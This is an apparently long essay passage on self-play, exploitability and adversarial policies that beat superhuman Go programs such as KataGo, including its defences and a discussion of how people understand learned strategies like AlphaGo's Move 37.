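- **Best responses:** Reinforcement learning finds a policy that does better against the current opponents, which may be far from the best response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a version of fictitious play that tolerates approximate responses, but its guarantee requires the errors to die away.

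None of this proves that a practical system will end up exploitable. It means that the convergence theorem gives no assurance that it won't.

### Do cycles shrink as players improve?

Self-play without averaging can still work if the game is *transitive*, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that self-play relies on this in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). Each new version is tested against the last one, and a win is a reason to expect it to beat earlier versions too only if the game is transitive.

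They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others. Here is an invented example with three agents, whose ratings are 0.2, 0.1 and 0:

| Match | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part | Expected result |
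|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| A against C | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

C has the lowest rating but beats A, which has the highest. If the cyclic part were 0.1 instead of 0.3, A would beat both others. How well self-play works therefore depends on how large the cycles are compared with the differences in skill. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, cycles outweigh differences in skill, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that self-play did far worse than methods that train against a population of agents.

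Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy reward practice and allow many styles, some of which counter others. As players improve, style matters less and skill decides more games. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. The best players are at the top, and players who try to lose are at the bottom.

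"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has many strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. In the proof's odd construction, each player fills half the board in a chosen order, which is enough to send the other about 1,000 bits of information. Each player uses these bits to announce an identity number. Both then look up the two numbers in a fixed table to see who should win, and the other player resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

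Nobody would play this way, and the construction is not evidence about strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments with nine games, most of them using about 1,000 agents that searched to different depths. The predicted shape appeared in all nine, but the Go board was only three points by three. *JiangJun* (2023) supports the idea with more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), in which cycles were most common at middling ratings.

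The choice of players weakens this evidence. Most were general-purpose search programs, and the xiangqi players were people trying to play well. Such a sample would rarely include a specialist that beats one strong program but loses to nearly everyone else. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the general problem. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, and not scissors, would conclude that paper is simply better. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a weak strategy that happens to beat them.

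Trained agents can also form cycles near the top of their own rankings. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents by self-play on Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden cards and a lot of luck. In 15 per cent of the trios drawn from the best 20 agents, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. If coin tosses decided each pairing, 25 per cent of trios would form cycles, so skill removed less than half of the cycles expected by chance. Some of the remaining cycles may be noise, since luck can decide which of two closely matched agents comes out ahead. The choice of training opponents had a clearer effect. Agents that sometimes trained against fixed outside players were the hardest for outsiders to beat, but they ranked 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents.

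### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

DeepMind expected cycles in StarCraft II, where armies counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do, and found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. AlphaStar's league was its answer to this problem. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent in it:

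- **Main agents** trained to beat everyone, including their own past versions, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** trained only against the current main agents.
- **League exploiters** trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that all its members shared.

The researchers regularly reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

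In smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. At the same steps, a score for how well the whole league resisted exploitation by other leagues rose from 6 to 35 to 62 per cent. Ratings alone are misleading, though. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for plain fictitious self-play, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for fictitious self-play.

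The league made AlphaStar more robust, but the public games did not measure how robust. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents could not study it and prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these games did not directly test whether opponents could exploit it over repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A league can fix only the flaws that its exploiters find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals and reports that these were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's kind of exploiter.

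### The public matches against OpenAI Five

OpenAI allowed the repeated play that AlphaStar's test had ruled out. Its earlier bot for one-on-one Dota 2 had been vulnerable to clever strategies, and OpenAI (2019) announced four days of public games to find out whether OpenAI Five was too. In April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but the rate without these is 99.0 per cent.

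Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. According to ONE Esports, one team won ten in a row by split-pushing, or attacking several parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found something that worked. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, which split-pushing avoids. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, so teams could repeat a successful plan against an opponent that never adapted.

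An average over thousands of visitors is therefore weak evidence of how well the best response would do. Better evidence comes from a second agent in the same paper, which OpenAI trained from scratch with the final version of its software and about 20 per cent of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. It beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The second agent was probably just a better player, so this is not evidence that a simple trick could beat OpenAI Five. But an equilibrium policy would have won half of those games, so OpenAI Five was far from equilibrium even though it had beaten the world champions.

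OpenAI Five's shaped reward also made the first premise less certain to hold. OpenAI subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own, which kept the training game zero-sum, but an equilibrium of that game need not be an equilibrium of Dota 2.

### Training a best response to AlphaZero

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a Go program, because that would mean searching the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues estimate it by freezing the program and training an opponent against it. Because the frozen program doesn't change, it is part of the opponent's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The opponent learned much as AlphaZero does, except that its search used the frozen program's policy head to predict the replies. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win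 more. In several small games where exact exploitability could be computed, the method recovered about 95 per cent of it or more.

Timbers and colleagues then tested it on two Go programs trained with AlphaZero's method, both using 800 simulations per move. The trained opponent won about 20 per cent of its games against the first program and 40 per cent against the second, although the second had beaten the first in 77 per cent of their direct games. They conclude that choosing the winner of a direct match can mean choosing the more exploitable program.

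These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. A copy of the frozen program would win half its games, so an opponent that wins 20 or 40 per cent has not yet found an exploit. The difference shows which program was harder to learn to beat, but that program could still be the more exploitable of the two.

The opponent became much stronger when it was trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then against versions with progressively more, up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report that it won around 90 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing a win rate of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. Even the lower figure implies an exploitability of at least 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

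### The weakest premise

The third premise is a theorem and the first holds for chess and Go, but the second is weak. Self-play reliably produces agents that beat their predecessors and most other opponents, but neither the theory nor the measurements show that it brings large systems close to an equilibrium. The training games also cover only the positions that the agent and its copies tend to reach, and an opponent can play into others.

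That leaves the conclusion open, because an agent far from equilibrium might still have no weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit with little training. A fair test would be to freeze the agent, let it search as much as it normally does, and train an opponent against it. To show such a weakness, the opponent should win well over half its games after far less training than the agent received. Wang and colleagues add that the opponent should also lose to players the agent beats. Otherwise it might simply be better at the game, as OpenAI's second Dota agent probably was.

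Training an opponent that reliably wins would show that the agent can be beaten, but failure would be harder to interpret because it could reflect how the opponent was trained. Timbers and colleagues' opponent went from losing most of its games to winning most of them after a change in its training schedule, with no change to the Go program.

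## How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo this way by freezing its strongest network of the time and training a much smaller network to beat it. The smaller network won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play far above human level, yet a beginner can beat the smaller network. It wins by reaching particular kinds of position that KataGo misjudges, and a few rules of Go are enough to understand how.

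### The rules behind the attacks

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*.

A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is *alive*, meaning it can never be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is *dead*, and players usually leave it on the board because capturing it would waste moves.

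A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that only its stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp–Taylor rules omit this step and count every stone left on the board as alive. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player, so a few otherwise dead stones can stop a large territory from counting. Wang and colleagues used a slightly milder version, which removes the opponent's stones from any area a player would keep even if they passed every turn.

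### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues train a program, the *adversary*, with a method they call *victim-play*. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the *victim*, and learns only from its own moves in those games. During its search, it uses the victim's policy head to predict the victim's replies, as did the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero.

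The first version of the method predicts KataGo's replies without running its search. This is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it otherwise. A second version runs KataGo's own search for every predicted reply, which takes much more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions per move and KataGo 4,096, a single move can require about 2.5 million evaluations. Most of the experiments used the first version.

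The adversary can query KataGo's network on any position but can't read its parameters. Its own network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and starts from random parameters, so at first it loses to any competent player. The researchers started it against early, weak KataGo networks and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. The adversary can learn even from defeats, because it has KataGo's extra outputs, such as the one that predicts who will own each point.

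### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search, and used 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo's network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It surrounds one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is overwhelmingly stronger. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but most of KataGo's territory doesn't count because the adversary's scattered stones are still there.

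Go players would object that KataGo had won. The adversary's scattered stones were dead, and two human players would have removed them before counting. On this view, the adversary exploited a scoring convention rather than a weakness in KataGo's Go. Some critics also suspected that KataGo passed early because of settings that make it behave more like a human player.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained under many rule sets, with this one at least as common as any other. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent after its last move before the end, but it won only three. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's small network predicted the same results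 almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard to score.

The reply is right on the narrow point, since KataGo's forecasts were badly wrong under the rules it had been given. But the attack is weak evidence about KataGo as people use it. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the adversary won only about 15 per cent of games. Another adversary, which used more compute to model KataGo's search, won 88 per cent at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16. Whether the adversary gamed its specification depends on what the researchers wanted. The attack met their goal of making KataGo fail under its own rules. If they had wanted a win that Go players would recognise, the Tromp–Taylor result would have been a poor proxy.

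The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called *seki*, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. Another adversary learned to beat the patched KataGo, but not the original, by setting up such standoffs.

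### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a different and much more serious attack. A Go expert on the team analysed in detail one game in which KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits per move.

| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | White opens badly, and KataGo's predicted chance of winning passes 90 per cent |
| 20 | White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board, which looks dead |
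| 21–73 | White plays mostly near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo |
| 74–188 | KataGo's stones close into a ring around the small group, while White slowly surrounds the ring from outside |
| 189 | White plays the move after which the ring can't escape |
| 190–298 | Play continues, with no way back for KataGo |

White's stones inside and outside the ring trap it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thought someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. In typical games, KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

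The attack also worked against the original, unpatched KataGo, so the patch was not to blame.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two figures are based on 50 games each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 72 per cent figure is roughly 58 to 83 per cent, so the drop between those two rows could be chance, but the decline from 4,096 visits is too large to be explained that way.

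Training this adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent as much, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits per move.

Midway through training, before it learned the ring attack, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. An early KataGo network, far weaker than the final one, resisted this attack better. The team's expert suspects that the weak network plays many needless defensive moves when ahead, as beginners do, and that some of these happen to save the group.

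### Why search helps only partly

KataGo's search relies on the same value head that misevaluates the ring. If the value head rates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, all of KataGo's moves score well, and little directs the search's visits toward moves that would save the ring. The search detects the danger only if it follows a line as far as the capture.

KataGo is more likely to find a winning move when it searches with more visits. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. In games won by an older adversary, an average of about 6.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance to win from the earliest possible capture. In games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million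 visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

### Beginners, experts and other programs

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the pass adversary easily. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search modeled people's replies as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the attack also transfers poorly between KataGo networks. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary, which is the kind of cycle that self-play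 theory has trouble with.

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

Human players were far better than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.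 Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post for players who want to try the attack, recommends starting to fill the liberties of the program's surrounding group even if counting suggests that you can't win the race. The program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. Its network processes a position in about 40 layers. After each layer it holds 256 grids of numbers, called *channels*. Each channel has one number, called an *activation*, for each point of the board.

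The researchers built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. They chose the stones so that the best move and the fate of every group stayed the same and the score hardly changed. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently. In the pair the researchers show in most detail, the activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board.

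The same channels stood out in a position from a real game and in one the researchers constructed. They changed less when the ring was safe anyway, and not at all when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, so these channels respond to the ring and not to just any change on the board.

In a second comparison, the researchers gave the same position to KataGo networks from before and after its developer, David Wu, began training it on cyclic positions. The networks differed most clearly in the same channels at layer 26, although they had begun to diverge several layers earlier.

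These channels are closely associated with the misjudgement, but they may not cause it. Wang and colleagues did not alter them to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed, and they accept that the error may arise in an earlier layer. They also did not establish what the channels represent.

Wu has proposed that KataGo overestimated the safety of ring-shaped groups because its network counted their liberties more than once. The network was *convolutional*, meaning that most of its layers combined information from neighbouring points, so a count of liberties could pass from stone to stone along a group. In an ordinary group the count stops at the ends, but in a ring it can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then look as safe as a group with twelve or eighteen.

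The activation study fits this idea but doesn't test it. The problem also goes beyond counting liberties. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A group that loops round on itself can live with two eyes that fail this test, so a program that relies on the rule will classify the living group as dead. People make the same mistake at first, but Wu says they usually learn the exception quickly.

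### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for KataGo. For each defense, they trained new adversaries against the defended program.

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary had won every game against KataGo playing without search, but after this training it won only 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

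For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they first trained KataGo against the latest adversary, in 18 per cent of its games, and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds if it had at least 16 visits. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games to the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

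The third defence tested whether convolution caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, in which each layer can combine information from distant parts of the board. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, the program plays as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

New adversaries beat all three. The last column of the table gives the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier training it built on, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

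| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
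| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467 per cent figure is misleading because the transformer had only a short training run and most of its adversary's training had taken place earlier, against KataGo. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did.

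Most of these attacks capture a ring, but the shapes differ. The researchers' page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the new adversary in the table's second-last row first gets KataGo to form *bamboo joints*. These are pairs of stones with two empty points between them, normally an efficient and secure connection. By about move 100, the joints are part of a large ring, and many of the adversary's stones nearby are in atari. KataGo then fills its own last liberty, when almost any other move, such as capturing one of those stones, would have saved the ring. This attack won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

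The *gift attack* relies on the *superko* rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by its publisher, FAR.AI, shows an example. KataGo, as White, makes the gift by adding a second stone to one already in danger, and Black captures both. KataGo cannot take the capturing stone, because that would restore the board to its position before the gift. Black then takes a key point and brings a dead group back to life.

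KataGo had trained under superko, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu has since examined the network's predictions in such positions and found that they stay the same when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless. The trap is only two or three moves deep, which helps to explain why search counters it better than the cyclic attack.

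### How much the defences achieved

Defences made attacks require more computation. Against the patched KataGo of 2022, an adversary reached a 94 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues guessed from the training curve that reaching 90 per cent against the network of May 2023 would take about 10,000 GPU-days.

Defending against one known adversary also takes fairly little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers could find the attacks with less computing power.

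But the defended networks learned to handle the attacks they encountered without learning the general idea of a ring. The adversary could make KataGo fail again by enlarging the ring or changing the small group inside it. Such changes make little difference to a person who understands the attack, because the remedy is nearly always to capture the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties.

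The transformer's defeat rules out convolution as the only cause. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that plays only itself may rarely build rings and never learn to punish them. Their experiment can't test this, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A program trained by some other method and attacked in the same way would be a better test. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

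### What has changed since May 2024

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because he and others kept adding examples to its training. He still regards the underlying research problem as unsolved. The number of possible fights grows with every variation in the groups' liberties and eyes, and with every extra group. Even after much more training, he expects the network to misevaluate some large ring with the right combination of features.

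Other researchers have changed the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the mixed network defends better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network in a 2024 version of this work was more robust but still vulnerable.

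The gains AI Sensei reported for KataGo's own transformer networks, released in the summer of 2026, were in ordinary games. Testing whether these networks also handle rings would require training a new adversary, and the earlier transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume they do.

### Does "superhuman" still fit?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if strong human players can reliably beat the best programs, those programs are not superhuman. Pelrine's wins support this. He used no computer during the games, broke no rules, and won even after giving the program nine handicap stones.

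One argument for still calling KataGo superhuman is that people did not find the attack on their own. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversary did. That is good evidence that the flaw was hard to find, but it doesn't make KataGo any harder to beat now that players know about it. Human champions also lose to prepared opponents, but unlike a network with fixed weights, they can adapt after a defeat.

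Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" to mean both that KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play and that no human can beat it. The first claim remains true despite the attacks, but the second was false for the versions Pelrine played.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call *human-robust*. In their hypothetical test, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand a few of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hint about what is coming. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win. Every defended program in their study failed, since an amateur playing in KataGo's place would have captured the stones inside the ring.

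The standard is demanding because the observer picks the moments when the program is weakest. It suits cases where one avoidable disaster matters more than average performance. Average strength matters more to someone who wants advice on an ordinary game, and Shin Jin-seo's handicap match suggests that KataGo is still a better guide than any professional.

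## What it means to understand a learned strategy

Professional Go players learned a great deal from studying with KataGo for years, but they did not notice that it misjudges rings of stones and can lose because of it. People use "understand" for at least four abilities, each with its own test.

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicting the agent's moves | Compare the predictions with its moves in new positions |
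| Giving reasons that experts accept | Ask experts to judge the reasons |
| Teaching people to play better | Measure their play before and after |
| Knowing the computation well enough to foresee failures | Name positions where the agent will fail, then try them |

### Having one ability without the others

Someone who knows nothing about Go can predict every move a Go program will make by running a copy with the same settings and random numbers, so accurate prediction does not by itself show understanding. Playing well is also not enough to predict another player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how well 15 versions of Stockfish, each searching to a different depth, predicted human chess moves. Even the weakest versions predicted strong players better than weak ones. Predicting a beginner requires a model of the mistakes beginners make, which differ from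 those of a weakened chess program.

Commentators often give convincing reasons for a move they failed to predict, and players can improve by copying a program's opening without knowing why it works. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) separate teaching from safety checks for a similar reason in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They propose that language models use conversation to teach people the models' concepts, but warn that this may miss important behaviours and is therefore less suitable for high-stakes uses.

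In small games, it is possible to know completely what a network computes. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a language model wrote every parameter of ten game-playing networks from the rules alone, without training. The researchers checked each network against a separately written program. Anyone with such a design can work out where the network will fail, but they will not necessarily be better at teaching the game. The paper also proves that the resources needed for an exact construction stay bounded for some games but grow with the number of positions for others.

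People can foresee some failures with much less knowledge. Kellin Pelrine could plan a win against KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones, even though he couldn't predict most of its other moves or say what its layers compute.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, is a good test case because people recorded their reactions at the time. AlphaGo, playing Black, made a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the project, said that players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made one on the fifth, which normally gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

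People knew at once that the move was rare. Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. That figure doesn't measure how good the move was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat.

Explaining the move took longer. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, first thought it odd, then repeatedly called it beautiful, according to a Wired article quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016). Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo and was watching with colleagues in London, told Dharna and colleagues that his group spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what the plan might be.

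In a popular account, Google DeepMind (2026) writes that the stone AlphaGo placed on move 37 was in exactly the right place about 100 moves later, and credits the program with incredible foresight. But the account was written after the game, and in any long game, a commentator who knows the result can pick out some early stones that turned out to be well placed. Evidence of foresight would be a search record that included the stone's later use, or games in which AlphaGo played a different 37th move and did worse. Without such evidence, the account shows only that the stone proved useful.

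There is better evidence that the move was good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo recommended one exchange of stones first and then the same move. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) compared the move with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. They found three properties, from a list they had already compiled, that held after AlphaGo's move but not after the alternatives.

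Such properties are more useful than talk of beauty or foresight because anyone can check them on the board. But they describe the positions that follow the move, not how AlphaGo chose it. To test whether the properties influenced that choice, researchers could change the position so that the move no longer produced them, then see whether AlphaGo still played it.

### Is there anything left to explain?

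Some people think AlphaGo's choice of move 37 is already explained by the fact that its search and networks gave the move the best chance of winning. In their view, reasons about shape or influence are human additions. One reply in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* argues that AlphaGo simply knows more about Go, and that there are no shortcuts to its knowledge.

The objective explains some behaviour. A program that earns the same reward for every win gets no more for winning by 20 points than by half a point, so it may give up territory when it is ahead if that makes the win safer.

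But the explanation that a program maximises its chance of winning fits every move it makes, including its blunders. KataGo was also choosing moves to maximise its chance of winning when it let its ring-shaped groups be captured. We can't use the explanation to predict when a program's estimate of that chance will be wrong. For Move 37, the open question is why AlphaGo's estimate favoured that point.

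*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that a second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might not have played the move. Training involves chance, and self-play might never have explored such moves. Both programs would have had the same objective, so the objective alone could not explain why one played the move and the other did not. KataGo's agreement with the move is some evidence that it was more than an accident of one training run, although this evidence comes from a single position.

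A more serious possibility is that no short reason exists, because the estimate depends on thousands of small features that have no names. A full explanation would then be long, but it would still exist. Plaat argues that a chess program doesn't necessarily understand an endgame just because it can produce the exact tree of continuations that proves a move best. A person can see why the move works by reading a tree of five positions, but if the tree has five million, they can have a computer verify the proof and still learn nothing that helps in the next endgame.

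### What Go players learned

Human players can learn from a program's moves without an agreed explanation of them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They scored every move by comparing it with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's choice gave a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 49 per cent, the player's move scored 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

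The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before 2016, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier.

Shin and colleagues tested whether Go players had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

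These tests are strong evidence against memorising whole openings, but weaker evidence against memorising local patterns. Silver says that professionals now study the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero discovered, and a player can repeat one of these sequences even when the rest of the board is new. KataGo is also an imperfect measure of play, since players lose no points for mistakes that KataGo also makes. The timing suggests that programs caused the improvement, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether they did.

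In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured the *strategic tension* of positions in professional games, which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They add a stone at a random point, use KataGo to find the groups and areas whose prospects change together, and average the results over many trials. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose, peaked in 2016–2019 and stayed above its old level.

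General improvement is an unlikely cause of the rise in tension, because tension is lower among stronger amateurs than among weaker ones. AlphaGo can't have started the rise either, because it began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. Those programs were much weaker than professionals, so it is doubtful that they changed how professionals played.

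The paper's evidence also doesn't fully support its title. Human error rates still rise in the middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions but still handle them less well than the programs do.

Go professionals could learn mainly from the programs' moves and evaluations. By contrast, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from inside AlphaZero.

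### A Diplomacy opening that an expert won't play

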